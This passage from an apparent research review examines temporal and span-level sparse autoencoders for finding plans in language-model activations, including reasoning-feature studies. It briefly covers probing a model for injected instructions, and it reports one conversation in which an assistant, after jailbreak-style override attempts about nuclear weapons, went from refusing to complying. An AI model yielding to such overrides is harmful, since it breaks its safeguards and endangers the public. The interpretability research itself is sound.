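Luo and colleagues also tested whether these directions influence Gemma's judgment. At various distances from the injection, they asked Gemma whether the text contained one, and moved its activation along the direction each probe identified. The direction from the slow features had the largest and most consistent effect on Gemma's answer, while those from standard SAEs had small or opposite effects. But the researchers made this change at the last token of the question, so the result doesn't show that Gemma had carried the information there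 from the injection.

The monitor read the injected instruction, but the agent in these recordings did not carry it out, so the study measures memory of an instruction rather than a plan to follow it. Luo and colleagues note that Gemma was only an outside observer, so they can't say whether the slow features would affect what an agent does.

### A billion parameters or sixteen thousand

Luo and colleagues argue that their design is simpler and better than Temporal Feature Analysis. The Persistent SAE adds one parameter to a standard SAE for each of its 16,384 features. The attention module in Temporal Feature Analysis adds about 1.07 billion parameters, more than six times as many as Pythia-160M has, which is one of the models it is meant to explain.

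Temporal Feature Analysis and the Persistent SAE had the same number of features, the same sparsity budget and the same 500 million training tokens. Temporal Feature Analysis explained 91% of the variance in Pythia and 62% in Gemma, while the Persistent SAE explained 93% and 73%.

This is a large gap for Gemma, and it conflicts with the results of Lubana and colleagues, whose method matched standard SAEs on the same model. They trained on twice as many activations, and a module with a billion parameters may need the extra data. They also report unstable training, in which the sparse part sometimes dominates and makes the prediction useless. This happened often in Llama models until they changed how the sparse part selects features. A method this sensitive could well do worse when another group trains it, even if it is not worse in principle.

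The two designs are also hard to compare on sparsity, so Luo and colleagues left Temporal Feature Analysis out of their main results. Both decoders use more values than the nominal budget of 20, with about 500 for the Persistent SAE and several thousand for Temporal Feature Analysis. When each decoder is limited to its 20 largest contributions, Temporal Feature Analysis explains only 24% of the variance in Pythia and 29% in Gemma. These figures are relevant to someone who wants a short list of features that accounts for an activation, but they are a less fair measure of the method itself, which deliberately leaves the context in a dense code.

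The comparison of how well short descriptions predict the features' activity has a similar problem. Luo and colleagues report scores of 0.93 and 0.89 for their Persistent SAE and 0.74 and 0.78 for the sparse part of Temporal Feature Analysis. But the Persistent SAE's scores cover only its fast features, which scored highest of its three groups. Across all its features, it scored 0.86 and 0.85, which is still higher than Temporal Feature Analysis but by a smaller margin.

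The difference in size may also be less fundamental than it looks. The module is large because it works with lists of 16,384 feature strengths, and four square matrices of that width already contain 1.07 billion numbers. Lubana and colleagues report that much narrower matrices give similar reconstructions.

### When the dictionary does the computing

The informal argument of 2024 came with a warning that a dictionary able to look back at earlier tokens could become as hard to interpret as the model itself. That warning applies to an attention module. To understand why a predicted code contains "evacuation", one would have to explain the module's attention weights, which may have little to do with the language model's.

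The code could also show something that the model doesn't represent at the current token. Suppose activations in articles about volcanoes often contain an evacuation direction. An attention module might learn to copy that direction from an earlier paragraph whenever the current activation seems to be about volcanoes, because this reduces the average error. At a token where the model no longer represents evacuation, the code would still show it until the sparse part corrected it. Someone looking for a persistent plan would then find persistence that came from the dictionary rather than the model.

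We can test whether a dictionary carries information forward from earlier tokens by holding the activation $x_t$ fixed, replacing the earlier activations with those from another text, and recomputing the code at $t$. A per-token dictionary would give the same code, because its code depends only on $x_t$. Any change in the code must come from the dictionary's use of earlier activations. To support a claim that a plan is present at $t$, the feature should remain active after the replacement, or steering at $t$ should show that the model uses it.

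The Persistent SAE would change under this test too, because 50–70% of the total size of its states comes from the previous token. Its memory is more transparent, though. Each state is a weighted sum of one feature's earlier strengths, with weights that depend only on $c$ and the distance, so a reader can calculate exactly how much each earlier token contributed. This transparency is a better argument for the design than its small lead in reconstruction. However, the design cannot select what to retrieve, and retrieving a rhyme from a newline requires that selection.

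A more powerful dictionary can help when the model's attention makes a complicated selection, because a dictionary that can only average will describe that selection badly. But researchers need to be able to tell the model's selection from the dictionary's, and Lubana and colleagues have so far tested this with few interventions. They leave systematic tests, including changing the codes while a model generates text, to future work.

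### Models with an explicit memory

Some newer language models have a memory that resembles a Persistent SAE's. Many layers of the Qwen3.5 models use Gated DeltaNet instead of ordinary attention. In these layers, each token adds a small matrix to a fixed-size memory, and later tokens read from it. A forget gate between 0 and 1 shrinks the old contents at each step. If the gate stays at 0.99, the strength of a piece of information halves in 69 tokens, as in the earlier example, but the information doesn't have to enter at a hundredth of its strength. The model also sets a new gate value at each token, so it can keep some contents longer than others.

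Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trains a dictionary whose entries have the same form as these additions to memory. In tests on Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young replaced what the model had written at one token with a single dictionary entry. This kept the model's output closer to the original than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. Young also derived a formula for how much a write affects a later word. The formula multiplies together the forget gates between the two tokens, how well the later token's query matches the write, and how strongly the write favours the word. It predicted the effects almost perfectly for eight entries tested in detail. In a broader test of 2,000 artificial writes, it usually got the direction right but predicted the size poorly.

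This approach could in principle show when a model stores a plan, how long the plan lasts and when the model reads it, without relying on a dictionary to infer what is in memory, but Young did not test for plans. In one experiment, Young wrote a direction for a chosen word into memory at three successive tokens. For words the model had considered moderately likely, this raised the share of continuations containing the word from a third to all of them. This shows that a write can cause a later word, but Young did not check whether the text before the word prepared for it. The method also did no better than chance in one layer of a four-billion-parameter model, and fewer than 1% of the dictionary's entries reappeared when Young retrained it from a different random start.

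## Giving one code to a span of text

Dictionaries with a memory still produce a separate code for each token. Two other approaches give a whole span of text a single code. One, the temporal crosscoder, encodes all the activations in a window together, so it can represent relations between them. The other averages the activations over a passage or a turn of dialogue and encodes the average. Averaging makes lasting signals easier to find but loses detail about individual tokens.

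### A shared code for a window

A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes the crosscoder as a dictionary with one sparse code that reads from and writes to several layers. As *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) notes, the same design can combine activations from different models or from different positions in a text. *Crosscoding Through Time: Sparse Feature Discovery Across Sequence Positions* (2026) applies it to positions and calls the result a temporal crosscoder. (An unrelated paper with the same main title, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), compares versions of a model saved at different stages of its training.)

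In the general form that *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes, each layer has its own encoder into a common code and its own decoder out of it. With positions in place of layers, a window of $w$ activations gives

$$z=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{w}W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}\,x_i+b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

$$\hat{x}_i=W^{(i)}_{\text{dec}}\,z+b^{(i)}_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ makes the code sparse. Training minimises the squared error over all the activations together, as *fmxcoders* (2026) explains for layers.

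Each crosscoder feature has a different direction at each position in the window. In Haiku's couplet, a per-token dictionary had separate entries for "rabbit" at the newline and "say rabbit" just before the rhyme. A crosscoder feature could combine them, with the first direction at one position and the second a few positions later. But positions are counted from the start of the window, so if the newline comes one token later in another poem's window, the feature no longer fits and the dictionary needs another copy of it.

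A joint code can also represent a plan that no single activation contains. In the toy case, one activation holds a bit $a$, another holds a bit $b$, and the plan is whether they agree. Two features that read both activations are enough:

$$f_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad f_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_1+f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
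| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two features sum to 1 when the bits agree and 0 when they don't, so even a linear probe can read the plan from this code. The crosscoder's encoder can compute both features because it adds the contributions from the two positions before applying its nonlinearity. A per-token encoder can't, because it applies the nonlinearity to each position separately.

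Training may not produce these features, though. The decoder has to reconstruct the bits, and a feature that shows only that they agree doesn't help it reconstruct either one, because each is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. If two features can be active at once, the dictionary can give each bit its own feature and reconstruct both perfectly. It would have to learn combinations such as "both bits are 1" only if it were limited to one active feature. A reader could then work out from the combination whether the bits agree, but ten bits would have 1,024 combinations. So encoding the activations together makes it possible to represent a plan spread across tokens, but the reconstruction loss does little to encourage it.

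The number of weights also grows with the window. An ordinary SAE with 65,536 features, for activations of 4,096 numbers, has about 540 million weights. A crosscoder of the same width, in the general form above, would need about 5.4 billion for a window of ten tokens and 69 billion for a window of 128.

*Crosscoding Through Time* also introduces TempBench, a set of synthetic and real-world tasks for dictionaries meant to capture structure over time. Temporal crosscoders beat conventional and time-aware dictionaries in both synthetic settings and in two of the four real-world ones, more than any other design did. The paper most emphasises the gain in detecting backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning. The correct features are known in synthetic data, but whoever builds the data also chooses their structure. The real-world tasks are therefore a better guide to usefulness, and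 two wins in four suggest that a joint code helps with only some kinds of structure.

If one code covers a span from the newline to the rhyme, a "rabbit" feature may be active only because the span contains the word "rabbit". A per-token code at the newline doesn't have this problem, because the model hasn't written the word yet. The feature is evidence of a plan only if it is active in a span that ends before the planned word.

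### Averaging a turn of dialogue

Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, as Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) point out in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short research notes from Anthropic. Their full paper, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, proposes to average the activations over one turn of a conversation,

$$\bar{x}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}x_t$$

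and train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct $\bar{x}$. The average has as many dimensions as a single activation, so nothing else needs to change. They trained such an SAE, with 32,768 features and a budget of 128, on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and other language models. A turn of 250 tokens then has about 128 active features, compared with about 32,000 feature activations in a per-token SAE with the same budget.

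Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones. This helps with a weak plan that the model carries at every position. Suppose a plan has a strength of 0.4 throughout a 100-token turn, and each word has a feature that reaches a strength of 6 at that word only. At each token, the word's feature is 15 times as strong as the plan's. In the average over the turn, the plan still has a strength of 0.4, but each word's feature has fallen to 0.06. The plan then has to be distinguished mainly from other lasting properties of the turn, such as its subject and tone, rather than from the words.

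Averaging over a turn works better when the SAE is also trained on averages. When Der and colleagues gave turn averages to an SAE trained on single tokens, its reconstruction error was 36% of the averages' squared length, compared with 10% for the SAE trained on turn averages.

In one example from this collection, the assistant claims that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. The most active per-token features concern digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged ones include "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The second label sounds more useful for monitoring a model, but the feature may represent the puzzle rather than the mistake. If the assistants in the collection usually get such puzzles wrong, most examples of a puzzle feature would contain wrong answers, and whoever labels it would notice the errors. Giving the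 SAE a correct answer to the same puzzle would show whether the feature depends on the mistake.

Der and colleagues also ran larger comparisons on 2,000 turns, with a language model as judge. In one test, the judge received descriptions of a turn's features and had to pick that turn from ten. In another, it received a summary of a turn and chose which of two lists of features described the turn more completely. For the per-token SAE, they ranked features either by their strongest activation in the turn or by the sum of their activations.

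| Features | Correct turn picked from ten | Comparisons won on completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token, by strongest activation | 95% | 67% |
| Per-token, by sum | 87% | 60% |
| Turn-averaged | 74% | 88% |

The per-token features identify a turn best because they preserve its distinctive details. The turn-averaged features describe it more fully, but the size of this advantage is uncertain. When Der and colleagues wrote the start of the judge's answer, a common way to control the format, its choices were close to random. Three other judge setups all favoured the turn-averaged features, with win rates from 63% to 83%. The labels may also have contributed to the advantage, since the model that wrote them was shown whole turns for the turn-averaged features and highlighted tokens for the others. A measure that compared the descriptions with the summaries without a judge also favoured the turn-averaged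 features, but by a small margin, 0.663 to 0.647.

### Influence from one turn to another

With one code per turn, an attribution graph has nodes for turns instead of tokens, which makes long conversations easier to study. Der and colleagues studied a 14-turn conversation from the same collection, in which the assistant first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally wrote repetitive nonsense. They traced the nonsense back to a feature for attempts to override a model's safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they used per-token features instead, they traced it to "chemical compound names" and "JSON".

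The example suggests that averaged features can reveal an influence that lasts for several turns, but it covers only one conversation, and the researchers assembled the final graph by hand. The graph's features describe what the conversation was about and what the user was trying to do. None of them represents something the assistant was going to write later.

A second experiment tests something closer to a standing instruction. Der and colleagues wrote a system prompt (the text that sets up an assistant before a conversation) with 12 paragraphs, each giving a different instruction. They then asked eight questions, each relevant to one paragraph, and measured how much of the prompt's influence on the answer came from that paragraph. In all eight cases, the relevant paragraph's share was higher than with a neutral question, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

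These changes are small, and summing per-token features over each paragraph gave nearly the same changes, from 0.4 to 1.9 points. In this case, the gain came from grouping the results by paragraph, which doesn't require a new dictionary.

### Predicting the neighbouring passage

An average over a span still contains much surface detail. For example, a passage of computer code has brackets throughout, so a dictionary that reconstructs the passage's average has to represent them. Wang and colleagues therefore compare training a span code to reconstruct its own span with training it to predict an adjacent span.

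They take two neighbouring chunks, $A$ and $B$, from the same document. Each is 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens long. They run Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model with nine billion parameters, on each chunk separately and average its activations at layer 21 to get $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. Let $F$ stand for encoding an average and decoding the result. Apart from a small term that revives unused features, the first two training losses are

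$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}}=\lVert F(\mu_A)-\mu_A\rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}=\tfrac12\Big(\lVert F(\mu_A)-\mu_B\rVert_2^2+\lVert F(\mu_B)-\mu_A\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

Mean-Chunk is trained with the first objective and applies the turn-averaged SAE's approach to passages instead of dialogue. Cross-Chunk is trained with the second objective and predicts each chunk from the other. A third version, Joint-Chunk, uses its whole code to reconstruct $\mu_A$ and the first half of its features to predict $\mu_B$. The main experiments weight reconstruction four times as heavily as prediction.

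Of the dictionary objectives discussed so far, Cross-Chunk's comes closest to rewarding features that represent plans. If chunk $A$ contains an announcement that the article will end with evacuation advice, a feature for that announcement helps to predict a chunk $B$ that contains the advice. But a feature for the article's subject also helps, and it helps for almost every pair of chunks, whereas such announcements are rare. The same encoder and decoder must also predict $A$ from $B$, so the loss rewards features for what the two chunks have in common more than features for what leads from one to the next.

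Properties shared across a document predict much of a chunk's average. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network without sparsity to predict one chunk's average from the other's, and it explained 68% of the variance. The language model had processed the two chunks separately, so it couldn't have carried a plan or any other information from one to the other. The network must have relied on similarities in the text itself, such as its subject, style and format.

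### General concepts and related passages

Wang and colleagues trained all the dictionaries in the study on the same billion tokens, each with 65,536 features and a budget of 128. To measure how many features represent general concepts, they drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and showed a language model ten texts that strongly activated each feature. A feature passed if at least six of the ten texts shared a concept or function that a surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could not explain.

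In Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of the features passed the test for general concepts, compared with 17.2% in a standard SAE. With samples of this size, chance can account for only a few points of the gap. The Temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues, which trains neighbouring tokens to share features, scored 16.8%. By this measure, averaging roughly doubled the share of general concepts, while the Temporal SAE's training did not increase it. The test counts a topic or a writing style as a general concept, so it doesn't show whether any of these features represent plans.

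Wang and colleagues also measured how often a feature persists from one chunk to the next. A feature's score is the share of neighbouring chunk pairs in which it is active in both chunks, minus the same share for pairs of chunks from different documents. For example, a feature active in both chunks of 6% of neighbouring pairs and 1% of pairs from different documents would score 5 percentage points. Cross-Chunk had the highest average score.

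Like the smoothness of the Temporal SAE's features, this partly reflects what the training rewards. The model processes each chunk separately, so a feature persists here only if the text activates it twice. The measure also favours common features. A feature active in a fraction $p$ of chunks can score at most about $p-p^2$, which is 25 points for a feature active half the time but 0.1 points for one active in one of every thousand chunks. A feature for a particular plan would probably be rare, so it would barely affect the average however long it lasted.

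The retrieval test is easier to interpret in practical terms. The task was to take one chunk and find another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two chunks shared very few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right candidate in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the best of the per-token dictionaries. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. The other candidates all came from different documents, though, so recognising the subject would usually be enough to find the right one.

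Wang and colleagues encoded each token before averaging the codes, which put the per-token dictionaries at a disadvantage for weak plans. A signal too weak to enter the code at any token is also missing from the average, even though averaging the activations first would have preserved it.

But averaging first doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues measured how many of a scientific paper's nearest neighbours came from its own field. The share was 70.6% with Cross-Chunk's codes, 66.7% with the standard SAE's and 66.6% with Mean-Chunk's. In that test, the whole improvement came from predicting the neighbouring chunk.

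### Plans that an average removes

Averaging discards the order of events. Suppose a model plans to explain a problem and then give advice, and that for 50 tokens each, its activations contain a direction $d_{\text{explain}}$ or $d_{\text{advise}}$ with a strength of 4. The average over all 100 tokens is

$$\bar{x}=2\,d_{\text{explain}}+2\,d_{\text{advise}}$$

and it is the same if the advice comes first. Real activations may differ a little more than this, because attention adds earlier context to later tokens. When advice follows an explanation, the activations during the advice may contain some trace of what came before, and that trace can survive in the average. The average thus preserves order only as far as the model has already recorded it at individual tokens. A temporal crosscoder doesn't have this problem, because it has separate weights for each position.

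Averaging weakens a plan most when the plan is held at one position, which is the arrangement the couplet experiments best support. A rhyme feature with a strength of 5 at a newline and zero elsewhere averages only 0.16 over a 32-token chunk and 0.01 over a 512-token chunk. Der and colleagues acknowledge that models may concentrate information at certain tokens, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence, and leave the effect on averaging to future work. One option would be to average only over line breaks and sentence endings. In a passage with four of these, the rhyme feature would average 1.25.

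Averaging over a longer span dilutes more kinds of plans. Der and colleagues applied their turn-averaged SAE to two whole documents, which they chose from about 50. The documents were about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens long, roughly 150 times the average length in training, and the SAE's features still covered more of their subjects than per-token features did. But a plan that is in force for 500 of 27,000 tokens would appear in the average at less than 2% of its strength. Only something that lasts for a large part of such a document is likely to appear in the code.

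Running the model on each chunk separately removes plans in another way. If a couplet's two lines fall in different chunks, the model has no access to the first rhyme when it processes the second line. Any plan that depends on the first line is then missing from the activations, and no dictionary could recover it. The researchers chose not to run the model on the whole document and average over chunks afterwards, because the activations in $B$ would then contain information about $A$, making $A$ too easy to predict from $B$. Predicting only $B$ from $A$ would avoid that shortcut, but $B$ would still contain information copied from $A$, and the dictionary could do well by representing that information instead of plans.

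Fixed boundaries also split plans. With consecutive chunks of $w$ tokens, two tokens $D$ apart fall in the same chunk with probability $1-D/w$ if $D$ is less than $w$, and zero otherwise. For chunks of 128 tokens, that is 75% for tokens 32 apart and 25% for tokens 96 apart. Overlapping windows would include every pair less than a window length apart, but no fixed window can include a plan longer than itself. Dialogue turns are a more natural unit than fixed chunks, though a plan that runs through several turns is still split across several codes.

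### From a span back to a token

Even if a span's code reveals a plan, it doesn't show where the model stores that plan. Wang and colleagues steered by adding a feature's direction at every position in both the prompt and the generated text, and Der and colleagues changed features at every token of a turn. These interventions can show that a direction affects the output, but not whether the model keeps the information at one token or repeats it at all of them.

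The averaged code can at least suggest where to look. Before the encoder applies its cut-off, it computes a weighted sum of the average activation, and this splits exactly into a contribution from each token. If $u$ is the feature's row of encoder weights,

$$u\cdot\bar{x}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}u\cdot x_t$$

In a span of ten tokens, an average of 2 could come from a value of 2 at every token, which would suggest a plan carried at every position, or from a value of 20 at one token and zero elsewhere, which would suggest a plan held at one position. The same calculation works for a temporal crosscoder, with a different $u$ at each position. The calculation shows only where the signal is, so researchers would still have to patch individual tokens to find out where the model reads it from.

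These contributions may also be hard to interpret, because the dictionary was trained on averages and fits single activations badly. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE's reconstruction error was 180% of the activations' squared length, which is worse than predicting zero. So Der and colleagues trained a nested version on both single tokens and averages. Its full set of features reconstructs each token, and half of those features alone must also reconstruct the turn's average. The nested version's error was 16.7% on single tokens, close to the 16.2% of an ordinary per-token SAE, and 11.6% on averages.

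The nested SAE's feature lists described a turn less completely than the turn-averaged SAE's did. In attribution graphs, however, its features accounted for more of the model's computation than those of either other design. The nested SAE also gives each turn-level feature a strength at every token, so a researcher could find a lasting feature in a turn's code and then patch the tokens where it is strongest.

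## Reasoning steps as a test

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and each step usually lasts a sentence or more. Researchers can therefore test per-token and span dictionaries on the same multi-token content. Several comparisons focus on backtracking, where a model gives up one approach and goes back to try another.

Such a step is hard to separate from the words that usually come with it. In DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the points where the model reconsiders, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). But either can occur without the other. Wang and colleagues give the example "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which expresses backtracking without "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance", which contains the word but no backtracking. A feature that is active at every "wait" would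 look like a backtracking feature on most reasoning text but would misclassify both of these sentences.

### Features that respond to cue words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this happens. (Theirs is a separate study from Ma and Rui's work on couplets.) They began with the usual way of finding reasoning features, which is to compare activations on reasoning text with activations on other text. The reasoning text came from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of questions on many subjects. The other text was general web text from the Pile. They sampled 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens, took each feature's highest activation in each text, and ranked the features by

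$$d=\frac{\text{average on reasoning text}-\text{average on other text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

They kept the top 100 features for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection. These candidates had an average $d$ between 0.68 and 1.04 in the three main models, so they did separate the two kinds of text.

Next, the researchers inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into web text, for example three single tokens or one three-token phrase. If a feature tracks reasoning, this shouldn't raise its activation much. They measured the rise with the same statistic and used each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting the tokens. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded at least weakly, with an effect of 0.2 or more. In the three main models, 23% to 66% showed a large effect, of 0.8 or more.

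This shows that a few words are enough to activate many of the features, but those features may also respond to reasoning. A feature that responded both to "wait" and to backtracking without "wait" would be in the same group.

Ma and colleagues put the features that had not responded through a second test, taking at most 20 from each combination. The language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature detects, then looked for two kinds of counterexample. It wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature, and it paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature to remove the activation while keeping the meaning. If a feature's peak activation on the original reasoning samples was 10, the first kind of counterexample had to exceed 5 and the second had to stay below 0.5. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three counterexamples of each kind.

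None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classed 236 of them with high confidence as confounds. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

The test is strict, though, because a feature that is right about 95% of passages would fail if the search found a few exceptions. Testing a feature with a well-established meaning the same way would show whether any feature can pass. The ranking used to choose candidates would also favour features for algebra or textbook prose, since mathematics problems differ from web pages in subject and style as well as in reasoning. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison and accept that reasoning may be distributed over many features.

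### Why a dictionary might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer an explanation in terms of the sparsity penalty. Suppose that every reasoning activation contains a cue of strength $a$ along one direction, plus a varied part of typical length $b$ spread at random over $n$ other directions. The dictionary has a feature for each direction, all at right angles. Under the L1 penalty, the cue enters the code with strength $a-\lambda/2$. Each piece of the varied part has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{n}$, and it too has to exceed $\lambda/2$. The share of the varied part's squared length that survives in the code is on average at most

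$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With $a=b=1$, $n=100$ and $\lambda=0.4$, $u$ is 2. The code keeps the cue at a strength of 0.8 but keeps only 1.2% of the varied part (the upper bound is 5.4%). The same threshold can remove a faint plan, but here the varied part is weak because it is spread over many directions, not over many tokens.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar limit for the form that keeps the $k$ largest features. The limit tightens as the varied part covers more directions. With $k=20$ and 1,000 directions, the code keeps at most 34% of the varied part on average.

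The model's assumptions already contain part of its conclusion. The varied part of its reasoning activations averages to zero, so the activations share only the cue, and no single direction could detect reasoning in general even without a penalty. If real backtracking has its own direction, shared by all its wordings, the theorem doesn't imply that an SAE would lose it. Ma and colleagues present the theory only as motivation for their experiments.

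### Features chosen around reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reach a much more positive conclusion. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. To find candidates, they picked ten words that R1 uses far more often than ordinary written solutions do, and that express uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They then scored each feature $i$ by

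$$\text{score}_i=s_i^{\text{near}}\,H_i^{0.7}-s_i^{\text{away}}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's share of all feature activity within two tokens before and three tokens after the ten words, and $s_i^{\text{away}}$ is its share elsewhere. The factor $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally. A feature tied to "wait" alone can't score above zero, and one that responds equally to two of the words has its first term multiplied by about 0.43. This removes detectors of single words but not features that detect hesitant vocabulary in general.

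Galichin and colleagues computed the scores on ten million tokens and examined the top 200 features by hand. They judged that 46 of them represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with these features by adding each one's direction at twice its maximum strength as the model wrote. The table covers four of the seven features they list. Accuracy is by majority vote over four responses, and length is the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens.

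| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3%, 12.4 | 93.2%, 3.9 | 50.0%, 7.9 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7%, 12.0 | 95.0%, 3.6 | 53.0%, 7.5 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7%, 14.7 | 95.4%, 4.1 | 52.0%, 8.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7%, 14.1 | 94.0%, 4.7 | 51.0%, 9.0 |
| 3942 | 56.7%, 11.1 | 93.0%, 3.4 | 46.5%, 6.7 |

Galichin and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 13.4 percentage points and relative length increases of up to 20.5%. The largest accuracy gain was on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so it amounts to four more correct answers. On MATH-500, the best feature gained 11 answers out of 500. Gains on this benchmark are somewhat inflated because the researchers had already used it to choose which of the 46 features to test further.

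Six of the seven listed features improved all three scores, so luck with one feature can't explain the pattern. But every feature is compared with the same unsteered results, so if those happened to be low, every feature would look better than it is. Steering with randomly chosen features would be a useful second baseline. The gains also may not come only from longer reasoning, because the feature with the largest gain on AIME made the reasoning slightly shorter on all three benchmarks.

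Ma and colleagues used the same steering formula and strength on their three top features in Gemma-3-12B and found no improvement. Accuracy on AIME stayed at 26.7% for one feature and fell to 20% and 10% for the others. On GPQA, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably disrupted the model's answers, and the results are weak evidence of what the features represent.

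Even successful steering doesn't establish what a feature represents, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input. Amplifying a feature for "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, which would then tend to make it reconsider. Ma and colleagues point out that such a feature could change how the model reasons without representing anything about reasoning. Researchers could test this by preventing the model from writing cue words like "wait" during steering. If it still reconsidered more often, the feature would have to work in some other way.

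Galichin and colleagues found better evidence by comparing models. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, the model before reasoning training, and then trained it further on reasoning text, on the reasoning model, or on both. They counted a feature as present if any entry in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. None of the 46 features was present at the start. After further training, 4% were present with reasoning text alone, none with the reasoning model alone, and 51% or 60% with both, depending on which was introduced first.

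The earlier model processed the same reasoning text, including its cue words. If the 46 features only detected those words, more of them should have appeared in that model. But Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that the same feature could point in a different direction after reasoning training and so miss the cutoff. The comparison also favours the final stage, because it is closest to the conditions under which they found the features.

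The two studies contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. Ma and colleagues tested the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, but they chose candidate features with their own ranking, so they did not specifically test the 46 features. Of their candidates, 77% responded to inserted tokens with one reasoning collection and 59% with the other. None of the 40 features that went on to the second test passed it.

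### Coding a whole step

Steering reasoning doesn't require an SAE. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) use steering vectors to study two models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, one based on Qwen and one on Llama. Like an SAE feature, a steering vector may act through the cue words it makes more likely.

Averaging the activations over each sentence before sorting sentences into types of step can reduce the influence of a cue such as "wait". As with turns of dialogue, averaging weakens a feature that is active only at that word much more than a signal that lasts throughout the sentence. It may not remove the cue entirely, because attention may copy information about "wait" to the tokens after it.

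A sentence's average also contains the subject of the problem and whatever else the sentence shares with the text before it. Wang and colleagues describe a design by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, that reconstructs a reasoning step given its earlier context. Because the context already supplies the shared information, the code can mostly represent what the step adds. This should work better for a change of approach, which is new when it happens, than for a lasting plan. If the model stated its plan three steps earlier, the context can supply it, and the code for the current step may leave it out even though the model is still following it.

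### Backtracking without the cue words

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a longer span helps. They had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, write 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words for each of five kinds of reasoning: causal explanation, planning, backtracking, working from an assumption, and generalising from examples. They used 400 passages of each kind to choose features and kept the other 100 for testing.

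For each kind of reasoning, they chose one feature from each dictionary that was active on many passages of that kind, but on few passages of the other kinds and few ordinary documents. A passage counted as detected if the feature's highest value in it exceeded a cutoff, which they set so that at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents would count as detected.

They then had the model write two new versions of each test passage, one that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words and one that did the reverse. The Mean-Chunk dictionary, which encodes the average over a passage, detected backtracking in 66% of the 100 passages without cue words, while the standard SAE and the Temporal SAE each detected it in fewer than 5%. This gap of more than 60 percentage points is too large to be explained by which 100 passages they used.

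Shared style can't easily explain the result either. The same model wrote the passages for all five kinds of reasoning, so a feature that responded only to that model's style would have been active on all of them, and the selection rule would have excluded it.

The results for the five kinds together are less impressive. Wang and colleagues score a feature by averaging the share of cue-free passages it detects and the share of cue-only passages it correctly rejects. The first two rows of the table are reference points that follow from this definition. The Joint-Chunk row covers three versions of the dictionary that both reconstructs a passage and predicts its neighbour.

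| Detector | Average of detection and rejection |
|---|---|
| Never active | 50% |
| Always active | 50% |
| Standard SAE | 46.6% |
| Temporal SAE | 25.9% |
| Joint-Chunk | 59.2% to 64.0% |

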